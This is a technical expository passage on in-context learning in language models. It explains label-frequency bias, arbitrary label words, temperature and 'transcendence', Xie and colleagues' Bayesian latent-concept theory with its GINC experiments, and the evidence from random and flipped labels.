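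The data generation view predicts some of this. After three positive reviews and one negative one, a reader who knows nothing else about the source should expect more positive ones, just as the urn with three red draws and one black gives red with probability 4/6. The preference is a mistake only because the researchers test on equal numbers of positive and negative reviews. But no estimate of label frequencies explains why a GPT-3 model with 2.7 billion weights answered "negative" nearly 90% of the time when the same prompt had the negative review last.

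Zhao and colleagues measured such preferences by replacing the review with "N/A". With one prompt, the model still gave "positive" a probability of 61.8%. Dividing the model's probabilities for real inputs by these baseline values raised average accuracy by up to 30 percentage points.

Small open models still tend to favour one answer label over another. Bhatt and Ivanova (2026), in *RBCorr*, tested 12 models from the Falcon3, Gemma3 and Llama 3.1 families. On yes-or-no questions about short stories, split evenly between the two answers, the base version of Llama 3.1 8B gave the same answer 91% of the time and was right 59.0% of the time. The instruction-tuned version gave its more common answer 63% of the time and was right 86.6% of the time. Correcting for label preference raised the accuracies to 87.9% and 88.7%, so nearly all of the original difference between the two versions came from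 that preference. Larger models were also usually less biased. A correction estimated for one model or prompt format worked on another in only about 10% of cases.

Frontier models show little of this on questions they can answer. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) reports that shuffling the options of 1,037 law school admission questions changed the accuracy of GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro by 0.1 percentage points. Preferences can reappear when the evidence is missing. When models saw only the options of legal questions, *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) found a strong preference for certain positions in Claude Sonnet 4.6 and almost none in GPT-5.6. We would expect preferences to reappear in this way from Bayes' rule, since a prior matters most when there is little evidence.

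*On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the labels of demonstrations only marginally influence the position preferences of GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V4. In smaller models, labels can have a large effect, but mainly in one direction. In *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026) used Llama 3.1 8B to judge whether answers to questions about videos were acceptable. Human annotators accepted 56.5% of the answers. The model accepted 86.0% when its prompt contained three "Yes" examples and one "No", and 58.0% when it contained one "Yes" and three "No". A model that estimated label frequency from its examples should accept more answers when most are labelled "Yes" and fewer when most are labelled "No". However, the researchers had only one set of examples for each imbalance, and the set with more "Yes" labels also contained a different mix of questions.

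### Arbitrary label words

Labels need not be meaningful. Some models can sort reviews from demonstrations in which "foo" stands for positive and "bar" for negative, although hardly any text uses the words in this way. Chiang and Yogatama (2026), in *Pelican Soup Framework*, trace this ability to an ordinary feature of writing. A name or pronoun takes its meaning from the document it appears in and keeps that meaning throughout. "She" may be a surgeon in one story and a child in another. To predict such text well, a network must infer what the word stands for in the document at hand, and demonstrations define "foo" in much the same way. (The framework takes its name from a riddle game in which players reconstruct a story by asking yes-or-no questions.)

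In this theory, the latent concept $z^*$ is the link between label words and meanings, such as "foo" with "I like the movie". The model's probability for a text is an average over all possible links, so it is at least $\Pr(z^*)$ times the probability of the text under the right one. Assume that under the right link the correct label word is certain, and that the reviews are at least as probable as they would be otherwise. The average log loss over $T$ labels is then at most

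$$\frac{1}{T} \log_2 \frac{1}{\Pr(z^*)}$$

If a link has prior probability 1/1024, having to learn it adds at most 10 bits to the total log loss, or half a bit per label over 20 labels. Less usual links add more. Using "positive" for bad reviews should add an especially large amount, and experiments with flipped labels give evidence about this prediction.

Chiang and Yogatama make the strong assumption that the correct label word is certain, which they derive from the premise that documents do not contradict themselves. This premise excludes "bar" after a good review, but a document could also continue consistently with something that is not a label. An earlier version of the theory, *Understanding In-Context Learning with a Pelican Soup Framework* (2024), addresses this possibility. Either the evaluator restricts the answer to label words, or the model must also infer that it is reading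 a kind of document in which a label always follows the input. The extra inference makes the bound larger. Instruction tuning adds many documents in which a label follows the input, which would explain why it helps.

As a test on real text, Chiang and Yogatama gave GPT-2 Large 16 demonstrations in which "he thought" or "she thought" followed each review. The pronoun served as the label. These are the percentages of correct answers, where guessing would give about 50:

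| Label words | Film reviews (SST-2) | Product reviews (CR) | Film reviews (MR) | Subjective or objective (Subj) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 63.0 | 61.7 | 59.2 | 51.0 |
| foo, bar | 51.7 | 53.7 | 52.2 | 57.1 |
| he, she | 65.3 | 62.9 | 56.7 | 62.2 |

Pronouns worked better as labels than "foo" and "bar" on every task, as expected if the model learned from text in which pronouns often change their meaning. But the pronoun prompts also had a different sentence structure, which may explain part of the gain. When the researchers trained a small transformer on artificial documents, label words that were rare in training worked almost as well as common ones.

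### Correct labels and typical labels

Even with a good map from strings to labels, the most probable label may be wrong. The third premise of the data generation view is that the label the user wants is the one the corpus would contain at that point. This premise can fail because pre-training rewards a model for predicting what people write, including their errors. If 70% of the texts that answer some question repeat a misconception, a model that fits the corpus perfectly gives the misconception a probability of 0.7. If writers disagree about whether a bleak but admirable film should be labelled "positive", the model's probabilities will reflect that disagreement.

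Demonstrations with correct answers may shift weight towards better-informed writers, provided the corpus contains such writers and the prompt distinguishes them from others. How often deployed models make false statements also depends on post-training.

This might suggest that a model can be no better than the people it imitates. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, prove a version of that claim and then show how to escape it. Suppose $k$ experts each answer every kind of question equally often, and expert $i$ gives answer $y$ to question $x$ with probability $f_i(y \mid x)$. A model that fits their answers perfectly has the distribution

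$$\bar{f}(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{i=1}^{k} f_i(y \mid x)$$

If the model draws its answers from this distribution, its expected score is the average of the experts' scores, which cannot exceed the best expert's score.

The escape is to draw answers differently. Developers usually set a temperature $\tau$, which raises each probability to the power $1/\tau$ before rescaling. At $\tau = 1$ the distribution is unchanged. As $\tau$ approaches zero, the most probable answer takes all the probability, which amounts to a majority vote among the experts. (An evaluator who picks the most probable label word is doing the same thing, restricted to the accepted words.)

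Whether the vote helps depends on how the experts err. Imagine a question with four options, on which every expert is right 40% of the time. In one case their errors scatter evenly over the three wrong options. In the other, they choose one particular wrong option 50% of the time and the remaining two 5% each. The model's chance of a correct answer is then:

| Temperature | Scattered errors | Shared error |
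| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 57% | 39% |
| 0.25 | 84% | 29% |
| Near 0 | 100% | 0% |

Low temperature removes errors that differ from one writer to the next and entrenches those that most writers share.

Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on chess. They trained transformers with 50 million weights to predict moves in online games by players rated up to a set limit. At a temperature near zero, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of roughly 1500. The gain came mainly from a small number of positions, which is expected if weak players usually find reasonable moves but blunder in different places. A model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass those players. The researchers attribute this to a lack of diversity, and the moves in that dataset did vary less in common positions. They also note that removing human errors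 does not show that a model can find solutions beyond any human expert.

Abreu, Zhang and colleagues reproduced the effect in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025), using facts about fictional people and places. They simulated 100 experts, each of whom knew a random 20% of the facts and had false beliefs about the rest, and fine-tuned GPT-2 on what the experts wrote. At temperature zero, the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly. The experts' errors were independent by design, but Abreu and colleagues acknowledge that real non-experts often share misconceptions.

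They therefore describe another route, which works even at temperature 1. Zhang and colleagues had assumed that all experts write equally often about every subject, but lawyers write more about law and cryptographers more about cryptography. Suppose each is right 90% of the time in their own field and 30% in the other's, and writes 90% of the texts in their own field. Over questions split evenly between the fields, each expert alone scores 60%. A model that fits the corpus scores 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.3, or 84%, because it gives more weight on each question to the writer who is likely to know the answer. This mechanism helps only if the people who write most about a subject tend to be the ones who are right about it. If a misconception is popular mainly among people who write a lot about it, the same mechanism favours the misconception.

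A model might also combine facts that no single writer knew together. For instance, it could answer where a company's founder was born by learning who founded the company from one source and where that person was born from another. The training data does not cover such questions, so the loss does not determine the model's answers to them. Whether it answers correctly depends on whether it has learned to chain facts or has only memorised them.

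## How examples in a prompt pick out a pattern learned from the corpus

Label generation gives the right answer only if the demonstrations shift the model's prediction towards the right generator. Xie and colleagues proved that this happens under certain conditions, for an artificial corpus simple enough to analyse completely. Each document in that corpus has one latent concept, and the demonstrations in a prompt are evidence about which concept they share.

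### Documents with a hidden concept

Each document has a concept $\theta$, drawn from a family $\Theta$ with prior probability $p(\theta)$. A hidden Markov model whose transition probabilities depend on $\theta$ then generates the document's tokens. Given $\theta$, each hidden state depends only on the previous one.

In a corpus of biographies, the nationality might usually follow the name under one concept, and the occupation might usually follow it under another. A reader sees the words but not the concept or the states, such as name or nationality. Since the concept stays the same throughout a document, the first sentences are evidence about how later ones will go. The Stanford AI Lab post gives a real example of this consistency, a FAQ page that alternates between questions and answers.

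A prompt is generated differently. Its writer has one concept in mind, the prompt concept $\theta^*$. For each demonstration, a starting state is drawn from a separate distribution $p_{\text{prompt}}$, and the hidden Markov model runs under $\theta^*$ for $k$ tokens. The first $k-1$ tokens are the input and the last is the label. A delimiter separates each demonstration from the next. For example, a prompt might contain "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and "Marie Curie was", each on its own line. GPT-3's most probable continuation is "Polish".

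Such a prompt is improbable under the corpus distribution. A biography that has just given Einstein's nationality normally goes on to his occupation, not to Gandhi. Xie and colleagues therefore had to show that a model that fits the corpus exactly can still identify the right concept from text that would hardly ever appear in the corpus.

### How the weight settles on one concept

$S_n$ denotes the $n$ demonstrations with their delimiters. If the model fits the corpus exactly, its prediction is the posterior predictive, which is the sum of each concept's prediction weighted by $p(\theta \mid S_n, x_{\text{test}})$.

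By Bayes' rule, the weight of a rival concept $\theta$ relative to the prompt concept is

$$\frac{p(\theta \mid S_n, x_{\text{test}})}{p(\theta^* \mid S_n, x_{\text{test}})} = \frac{p(\theta)}{p(\theta^*)} \; e^{\,n\, r_n(\theta)}, \qquad r_n(\theta) = \frac{1}{n} \ln \frac{p(S_n, x_{\text{test}} \mid \theta)}{p(S_n, x_{\text{test}} \mid \theta^*)}$$

Here $r_n(\theta)$ is the average amount, per demonstration, by which the prompt favours the rival. If it settles at a negative number, the rival's relative weight shrinks exponentially. At −0.5 per demonstration, for instance, 20 demonstrations reduce the weight by a factor of about 22,000. The prior ratio stays fixed, so enough demonstrations can overcome any prior preference for the rival. Once the weights of all rivals have vanished, only the term for $\theta^*$ remains in the sum, and the model predicts as if the prompt concept were given.

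Take a corpus with two concepts. Concept A has prior probability 0.9 and follows a name with a nationality 80% of the time and an occupation 20% of the time. Concept B has prior probability 0.1 and does the reverse. The names are equally likely under both. A user wants occupations and gives examples such as "Marie Curie: physicist". Each one is four times as probable under B as under A, so it multiplies the odds of B by 4:

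| Occupation examples | Odds of B against A | Probability of B | Probability that the next label is an occupation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.26 |
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.38 |
| 2 | 1.78 | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| 3 | 7.11 | 0.88 | 0.73 |
| 4 | 28.4 | 0.97 | 0.78 |

After two examples, an occupation is the more likely label. Its probability levels off at 0.8, because B itself gives a nationality 20% of the time.

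The table ignores the delimiters. Suppose documents of type A are mostly lists with one person per line, while documents of type B are mostly running prose. A line break after the label might have probability 0.5 under A and 0.1 under B. Each line break in the prompt then favours A by a factor of 5, so an example and its delimiter together multiply the odds of B by 4/5, or 0.8. As the number of examples rises from zero to four, the probability of B falls from 0.10 to 0.08, 0.07, 0.05 and 0.04. The probability of an occupation falls from 0.26 to 0.23, even though every label in the prompt is an occupation.

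More examples make the answer worse here because the layout the user chose is stronger evidence for A than the labels are for B. The model's predictions are still consistent with the corpus, where text with one person per line comes mostly from A.

### When demonstrations carry enough evidence

In bits, each occupation counts 2 in favour of B and each line break counts about 2.32 against it. A prompt drawn from B would sometimes contain a nationality, which counts 2 against B, so the average evidence per label would be only 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 2 = 1.2 bits. This average is the KL divergence of B's distribution over labels from A's.

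The distinguishability condition makes the same comparison for a general prompt. For every concept $\theta$ other than $\theta^*$, it requires

$$\sum_{j=2}^{k} \mathrm{KL}_j(\theta^* \,\|\, \theta) \; > \; \varepsilon_{\text{start}} + \varepsilon_{\text{delim}}$$

The term $\mathrm{KL}_j$ is the expected divergence between the prompt's distribution for the $j$-th token of an example and the rival's, given the earlier tokens of that example. The left side is therefore the average evidence in one demonstration, excluding its first token. The right side contains bounds on the misleading evidence that can arise because each example starts afresh ($\varepsilon_{\text{start}}$) and because delimiters may be more common under the rival ($\varepsilon_{\text{delim}}$).

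The sum includes the tokens of the input as well as the label, so longer examples help. If each example in the corpus of biographies gave two separate facts worth 1.2 bits each, the average evidence would be 2.4 bits per example. That just exceeds the 2.32 bits lost at the line break, so the evidence would eventually favour B. Xie and colleagues tested this prediction on GPT-3 with LAMBADA, in which the model completes a passage with its last word. Accuracy was 69.8% with five demonstrations of 200–300 characters and 70.7% with five of 500–600 characters. Repeating the short demonstrations to make the prompt longer did not help (69.6%). The gain from longer examples is under one percentage point, so it supports the prediction only weakly.

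The condition is sufficient but much stricter than necessary. Its error terms are worst-case bounds, and the proof counts the difference in delimiter probabilities twice, so the formula would subtract at least 4.6 bits for the line break when the actual loss is 2.32 bits. The other term, $\varepsilon_{\text{start}}$, is the logarithm of $1/c_8$, where $c_8$ is a lower bound on the probability that a document starts in any given hidden state under the prompt concept. With 100 states, $c_8$ cannot exceed 1/100, so the term is at least 6.6 bits. A realistic description of English would need far more states. Each demonstration would then have to provide much more evidence to meet the condition, and the theorem may offer no guarantee for short prompts that work well in practice.

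The prompt may never rule out rivals that fail the condition, but a rival that is hard to tell apart from the prompt concept also produces similar text. Under further assumptions, Xie and colleagues prove that the extra error from such rivals shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/k$ as the example length $k$ grows.

### The theorem and its assumptions

The theorem rests on five numbered assumptions:

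1. Delimiter states: certain hidden states always emit the delimiter, and no other state ever does.
2. Bounded delimiter probabilities: from any state, the probability of moving to a delimiter state is above some $c_1 > 0$ under the prompt concept and below some $c_2$ under every other concept. The probability of starting a document in a delimiter state lies between $c_3$ and $c_4$.
3. Similar starts: under the prompt concept, the states that follow a delimiter in the corpus have nearly the same distribution as the states in which the prompt's examples start. The total variation distance between the two (half the sum of the absolute differences in probability) is less than $\Delta/4$, where $\Delta$ is the gap in probability between the best and second-best label for the query.
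4. Well-specification: the prompt concept belongs to the family $\Theta$.
5. Regularity: under the prompt concept, any state can follow any other, any state can start a document, and for each token there is a state that can emit it. The prior covers the whole family and is bounded.

Theorem 1 says that if the prompt concept is also distinguishable, then as $n \to \infty$,

$$\arg\max_y \; p(y \mid S_n, x_{\text{test}}) \;\to\; \arg\max_y \; p_{\text{prompt}}(y \mid x_{\text{test}})$$

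The most probable label under the corpus distribution becomes the best answer to the query, and the error rate approaches the lowest any predictor could achieve.

Under the corpus distribution, the examples are dependent because each one affects the next through the hidden state. A delimiter narrows the possible states to the delimiter states, so the proof can treat the examples as independent with a bounded error for each. Distinguishability ensures that the evidence against each rival concept exceeds this error, so $r_n(\theta)$ ends up negative for every rival. Even after the right concept has all the weight, the distribution of the query's starting state may differ between the corpus and the prompt. Assumption 3 keeps the resulting change in each label's probability below $\Delta/2$, so no other label can overtake the best one.

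The theorem guarantees only the top label, not the probabilities, and it does not say how many demonstrations are enough.

For real text, Assumption 1 is reasonable if the delimiter is a line break and the corpus uses line breaks mainly to separate things. It fails if the delimiter also occurs inside the examples. *Think in Sentences* (2026) compared markers for sentence boundaries and attributed the advantage of invented tags to their lower ambiguity.

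Assumption 2 demands little by itself, since $c_1$ may be tiny and $c_2$ close to 1. But the larger the ratio of $c_2$ to $c_1$, the larger $\varepsilon_{\text{delim}}$ becomes, so the theorem is useful only if delimiters are about equally common under all concepts. In practice, the choice of delimiter can matter a great deal. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, tried 30 different characters between demonstrations and changed nothing else. These are the accuracies on MMLU exam questions, in per cent, for instruction-tuned models from 2024:

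| Model | Best delimiter | Worst delimiter | Average of all 30 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52.0 (line break) | 33.7 (&) | 39.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 60.2 (!) | 30.8 (?) | 43.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 65.0 (!) | 41.5 (#) | 49.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 80.2 (!) | 64.2 (closing bracket) | 73.7 |
| GPT-4o | 78.6 (@) | 33.0 (?) | 69.3 |

GPT-4o has the widest range, but its average is close to its best score, so most characters did little harm. All five models had undergone post-training, which the theorem does not cover, and a strange delimiter may disrupt the form of the answer rather than the inference of a concept. In another experiment, which is closer to the theory, the researchers replaced meaningful labels with arbitrary ones such as "class_00", so a model could learn what each label meant only from the demonstrations. On one such task, sorting bank customers' questions by intent, Llama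 3.1 8B's accuracy varied between 20% and 80% depending on whether a space or a line break separated the examples. Spaces occur throughout ordinary text, so a model cannot tell from a space where an example ends, contrary to Assumption 1. Stating the delimiter at the top of the prompt helped, raising Qwen2.5 7B's average on MMLU from 49.7% to 63.9%.

Assumption 3 is plausible for queries with one clearly best answer, but if two labels are nearly tied, it requires almost perfect agreement between the prompt and the corpus. Nobody can check Assumption 4 for a real corpus, because nobody has a list of the corpus's concepts. Tasks with no prior probability also violate it. Assumption 5 is mild, since hardly any continuation of a text is impossible, but the tiny probabilities that satisfy it also make the error terms in the distinguishability condition large.

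Two more assumptions are unnumbered. The first is that the language model fits the corpus exactly. Whether real models' predictions follow Bayes' rule has to be tested separately. The second is that documents come from hidden Markov models, which is false of real text but not essential to the idea. *Towards Auto-Regressive Next-Token Prediction* (Gong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) lets each token depend on all earlier tokens in its document, and replaces the exact fit with bounds on the expected error of a model trained on a finite number of topics and sequences. The bounds extend to topics absent from training if those topics come from the same distribution as the training topics. *On the In-context Generation of Language Models* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proves a related result for a different latent-variable model, in which the ability to continue a pattern of examples follows from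 the repetition of topics.

### An artificial corpus that matches the theory

To test the theory, Xie and colleagues built a small artificial corpus called GINC. The process that generates it can be pictured as moving around a table with ten rows for people and ten columns for properties such as name or nationality. The hidden state is the current cell, and the token is that cell's contents. One column contains only the delimiter. At each step, the process stays in the same row at least 90% of the time, as a biography stays with one person, but it changes columns according to the concept. The corpus has five equally likely concepts and 1,000 training documents, with about 10 million tokens in all.

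In a prompt, every example starts in the same column and a random row. The correct answer is the most probable next token under the prompt concept. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that this setup may violate Assumption 3, but in-context learning still worked. Accuracy rose with the number of examples and with their length. For vocabularies of 50, 100 and 150 tokens, the next table gives the loss on held-out documents and the in-context accuracy (in per cent) after 64 examples of ten tokens each. The LSTM in the table is a recurrent network.

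| Network | Weights | Loss (50) | Accuracy (50) | Loss (100) | Accuracy (100) | Loss (150) | Accuracy (150) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Transformer, 4 layers | 29M | 1.50 | 60.2 | 1.59 | 67.4 | 1.45 | 92.8 |
| Transformer, 12 layers | 85M | 1.33 | 81.2 | 1.42 | 84.6 | 1.28 | 98.4 |
| Transformer, 16 layers | 115M | 1.33 | 84.7 | 1.43 | 88.7 | 1.28 | 98.1 |
| LSTM | 28M | 1.35 | 95.8 | 1.44 | 95.8 | 1.31 | 99.2 |

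A larger vocabulary makes the task easier, even though there are more possible answers. To answer correctly, a network must infer both the hidden state and the concept. With more tokens available, fewer cells of the table share the same token, which makes this inference easier.

Xie and colleagues point out that the 12-layer and 16-layer transformers had the same loss with 50 tokens but different accuracies (81.2 ± 7.1 and 84.7 ± 3.4), though the difference is small and the 95% intervals overlap. The LSTM provides better evidence that loss does not determine in-context accuracy. Its loss was slightly higher than that of these two transformers, but it was 11 to 15 points more accurate with 50 tokens, possibly because an LSTM resembles a hidden Markov model. Models with similar loss can differ in in-context accuracy because text that looks like a prompt is too rare in the corpus to affect the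 average loss much.

Three further experiments tested whether the mixture of concepts matters, all with the 4-layer transformer and 50 tokens:

- After training on documents from a single concept, more examples did not improve accuracy. Nothing in such a corpus rewards a network for inferring a concept from context.
- Random training data that contained every possible transition between tokens did not produce in-context learning either, so exposure to many transitions is not enough.
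- After normal training, prompts from five new concepts also failed, as one would expect if Assumption 4 is necessary.

Training on a corpus with only five concepts does little to make a network learn anything more general than those five, so the last result may not hold for corpora with many more concepts.

The order of the examples also mattered. The researchers took ten sets of four examples and tried all 24 orders of each. Accuracy varied by 10 to 40 percentage points between orders of the same set, much as it does for GPT-3. Theorem 1 does not rule this out, since it concerns the limit of many examples. Even an exact predictor would respond to order in GINC, because documents usually stay in the same row across a delimiter. The last example is therefore evidence about the row where the query begins, but in a prompt that evidence is misleading.

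In a variant with 12 concepts and more predictable transitions, accuracy was lower with a few examples than with none, and recovered only as more were added. Xie and colleagues suggest that the prompt's unfamiliar structure is distracting at first. The example with nationalities and occupations shows how this could happen, since a delimiter can hurt more than a single example helps.

### Which structure in real text matters

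GINC's documents are sampled from five transition tables, so its results don't show whether ordinary text contains the structure that in-context learning needs. In *Parallel Structures in Pre-training Data Yield In-Context Learning*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024) looked for that structure in web text. Ordinary text rarely contains lists of inputs and labels, but it often has pairs of phrases built on the same template. One of their documents includes "mortality rates again in 2015" and, a little later, "Infant mortality in 2013". They call such a pair a parallel structure and define it as two phrases in the same context window that follow the same distribution.

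To find these pairs, they used the idea that practice on one phrase should make the other easier to predict. Let $x_f$ be the last token of the earlier phrase and $c_f$ the text before it, and let $x_l$ and $c_l$ be the same for the later phrase. Starting from a trained model, they took one training step on the earlier phrase and compared the probability of $x_l$ before and after that step:

$$\alpha = \log \frac{p_{\text{after}}(x_l \mid c_l)}{p_{\text{before}}(x_l \mid c_l)}$$

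A large $\alpha$ means that the step made the later phrase much more predictable. In the pairs with the highest scores, they replaced the last token of the later phrase with a random one. They then continued the training of GPT-2 models on the altered text and tested them on nine simple tasks, such as changing the tense of a verb or copying the input, with 64 to 128 demonstrations. As controls, they replaced the same number of tokens at random, or tokens that depended on distant text without being part of a parallel structure. The figures are average accuracies above chance, in percentage points:

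| Weights | Unaltered text | Random tokens replaced | Other long-range dependencies replaced | Parallel structures replaced |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 345M | 34.8 | 34.9 | 28.1 | 16.7 |
| 744M | 38.6 | 42.6 | 37.6 | 24.3 |
| 1.6B | 38.7 | 41.2 | 37.6 | 24.0 |

Averaged over these models and a smaller one, breaking the parallel structures reduced in-context accuracy by 51.1%, compared with 1.5% for random replacement. For the two largest models, the reductions were 37% and 38%. When the researchers trained the models directly on 128 examples of each task, accuracy was nearly equal after either kind of damage. Breaking the parallel structures had therefore left the models able to do the tasks but less able to learn them from a prompt.

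Parallel structures are close to what the mixture model requires, since two phrases from one distribution in the same document are like two demonstrations of one concept. The phrases were 343 tokens apart on average, so they also train a model to use distant context. The random tokens removed this evidence, but they also trained the models to expect that the second phrase does not follow the pattern of the first. The experiment therefore shows that such training can undo in-context learning in a model that already has it, but not that in-context learning comes from parallel structures in the first place.

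Exact repetition is one kind of parallel structure, but it doesn't explain the whole effect. In-context accuracy still fell by 37.9% when Chen and colleagues left exact repetitions intact and broke only the other pairs. In *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) tested the role of repetition by training models with 1 billion weights from scratch on 41.7 billion tokens of text. For one model, they ignored the loss on every token that a network could predict by finding the previous token pair earlier in the text and copying. This removed 31.7% of the tokens from the loss without adding any noise.

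The change greatly weakened copying. After 5,000 training steps, the model continued a repeated random sequence correctly 13.3% of the time, compared with 93.7% for a normally trained model. But on 34 tasks whose answers are not simply copied from the prompt, such as naming a country's capital, the two models scored almost the same, at 19.5% and 20.6%. Some of those tasks have few possible answers, so the right one often appears among the demonstrations by chance. When the researchers excluded such cases, the model with less training in copying scored 22.1%, compared with 15.1% for the normally trained model. So a network can learn to use examples without much pressure to copy, and some of what looks like inferring a task in ordinary models is copying labels.

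If the right statistical structure is what matters, human language should not be necessary. Breslow, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Genomic Next-Token Predictors are In-Context Learners*, tested this in November 2025 with Evo2, a family of models trained to predict the next nucleotide in DNA. They wrote 100 rules that turn one string of eight bits into another, such as reversing it or flipping every bit. For Evo2 they encoded the bits as random nucleotides, and for Qwen3, a family of language models, as random digits. The models had to apply a rule to a new string after seeing it applied to others:

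| Model | 1 example | 16 examples | 128 examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Evo2 1B | 13.1% | 22.0% | 30.8% |
| Evo2 7B | 14.5% | 25.2% | 41.0% |
| Evo2 40B | 15.0% | 26.4% | 41.1% |
| Qwen3 14B | 14.0% | 22.9% | 33.8% |

Always guessing the most common output in the prompt did not become more accurate with more examples, so the models must have used the inputs. Evo2 7B also learned from its prompt to tell whether a stretch of human DNA is a promoter, a region where the reading of a gene begins. Its accuracy rose from 48.2% after one example to 63.6% after 16 and 68.6% after 256, compared with 50% for random guessing. Shuffling the labels of the 16 examples lowered accuracy to 50.2%.

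These results show that in-context learning does not depend on anything unique to human language, but they are not evidence that Evo2 is better at it than Qwen3, because the format was deliberately strange for a language model. Qwen3 14B copied the input correctly in only 12.5% of trials, although Qwen3 models do so easily when arrows and line breaks separate the strings. Breslow and colleagues also say that the experiment offers little insight into the Bayesian account, since nothing suggests that the models had already learned a rule for flipping bits.

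Structured corpora differ in how much in-context learning they produce. *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (2026) compared networks trained only on artificial sequences. A network trained on programs that a generator had learned to produce through self-play could use examples in its context to recall associations, reverse strings and find the largest number. A network trained on a fixed "universal prior" showed little in-context learning, and one trained on a probabilistic grammar recalled associations well but did poorly on the other tasks. Hidden structure in each sequence is therefore not enough for in-context learning across many tasks, which seems to depend on how varied that structure is across the corpus.

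## Recognising a known mapping or learning a new one

After training on five concepts, the transformer in the GINC experiments failed on prompts from new ones. Language models can nevertheless sort reviews into "foo" and "bar". Whether they have then learned something new depends on what one counts as new. Mao and colleagues distinguish two abilities:

- Skill recognition selects a generator that the model learned in pre-training.
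- Skill learning infers from the prompt a generator that the model did not meet in pre-training.

One proposed way to tell which ability a model is using is to check whether it can fit data from a function outside the class of functions it was trained on. This check is stricter than the definition of skill learning. A model trained on thousands of straight lines may never have seen one with a slope of 1.2, so inferring that line from examples would count as skill learning. But it would not pass the check, because the line belongs to a class the model was trained on.

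Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, use the similar terms "task recognition" and "task learning". In task recognition, the model identifies the task from the inputs and the labels, but ignores which label goes with which input:

$$p(y \mid x_{\text{test}}, \{(x_i, y_i)\}) = p(y \mid x_{\text{test}}, \{x_i\}, \{y_i\})$$

In task recognition, the model identifies a mapping it already learned in pre-training, so swapping labels between demonstrations has no effect. In task learning, the model learns a mapping from the demonstration pairs that was absent from pre-training. Mao and colleagues read these terms as describing whether permuting the labels changes accuracy. They consider their own terms broader, because a generator need not be a mapping from inputs to labels.

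A model's answers can depend on how a prompt pairs inputs with labels even when the model already knows the mapping. German schools give their best pupils a 1, while Russian schools give them a 5. Suppose that a corpus contains many marked essays of both kinds, and that a prompt pairs good essays with 1 and poor ones with 5. A model can use these pairs to infer that the German scale applies. Under Mao and colleagues' definitions, this is skill recognition. It differs from task recognition because permuting the labels could change the model's answer, and from task learning because the model already knew the scale.

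### Random and flipped labels

The best-known evidence that models recognise tasks comes from *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022). They tested six models, from GPT-2 Large with 774 million weights to GPT-3 with 175 billion, on up to 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets, usually with 16 demonstrations per prompt. When they replaced the correct labels in the demonstrations with labels drawn at random from the same label set, scores fell by only 0 to 5 points, with an average drop of 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice.

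Other changes lowered scores more. Replacing the inputs with sentences from an unrelated corpus typically lowered scores by 3 to 16 points. Replacing the label words with random English words lowered them by 5 to 16 points when the researchers compared the labels' probabilities directly. Min and colleagues concluded that demonstrations help mainly by showing the possible labels, the kind of input and the format. But even in their experiments, GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, lost nearly 10 points in classification when every label was wrong.

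Yoo and colleagues (2022), in *Ground-Truth Labels Matter*, repeated the analysis on 17 classification datasets and found a much larger effect. They fitted a straight line to accuracy against the percentage of correct labels, and its average slope was 0.309. At that rate, going from all correct labels to half correct lowers accuracy by about 15 points. On a hate-speech dataset, the difference between all correct and all wrong labels was as large as 80 points for GPT-J.

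That dataset has unequal numbers of each label, so corrupting the labels also changes their frequencies, and models are sensitive to those frequencies. Yoo and colleagues therefore repeated the test on several such datasets with balanced demonstrations. The slope was still 0.308 for GPT-J and 0.189 for the 20-billion-weight GPT-NeoX.

Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, flipped labels consistently instead of at random. If every good review in the prompt is labelled "negative" and every bad one "positive", a model that adopts the new mapping should score below 50% on the original labels. With 16 demonstrations per label, the average accuracy of text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model from 2022, fell from 90.3% to 22.5%. The original GPT-3 models never fell significantly below chance. PaLM, a Google model, fell to 31% without instruction tuning,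 but its instruction-tuned versions did not go below chance.

The researchers also replaced the labels with "foo" and "bar", which lowered accuracy a lot in small models but only a little in large ones. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the PaLM models with 8 billion and 62 billion weights scored near chance, while the one with 540 billion scored well above it. Instruction tuning raised the smallest PaLM's average accuracy with these labels by 9.6 points. Wei and colleagues concluded that instruction tuning makes models better at learning new mappings but strengthens their reliance on the usual meanings of label words even more.

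### Why the results seemed to conflict

Bayes' rule shows that random labels and flipped labels provide very different evidence. Suppose one generator labels reviews in the usual way and another swaps the labels, and each makes an error 10% of the time. Each demonstration with its usual label then multiplies the odds of the usual generator by 9, and each one with the opposite label divides them by 9. Suppose also that the odds start at a million to one in favour of the usual generator.

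With 16 random labels, the evidence roughly cancels, so the prior determines the prediction. The swapped generator becomes more probable than the unswapped one only if at least 12 of the 16 labels are wrong, which happens in about 4% of prompts. With consistently flipped labels, it becomes more probable after seven demonstrations. The same predictor can therefore be almost unaffected by random labels and still reverse its answers when the labels are flipped.

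This explains how the results of Min and of Wei can both be right, but not whether each result shows recognition or learning. A model unaffected by random labels might still follow a consistent new mapping. And a model that reverses its answers may be using a mapping it already knew, because its training corpus may contain some mislabelled or sarcastic reviews.

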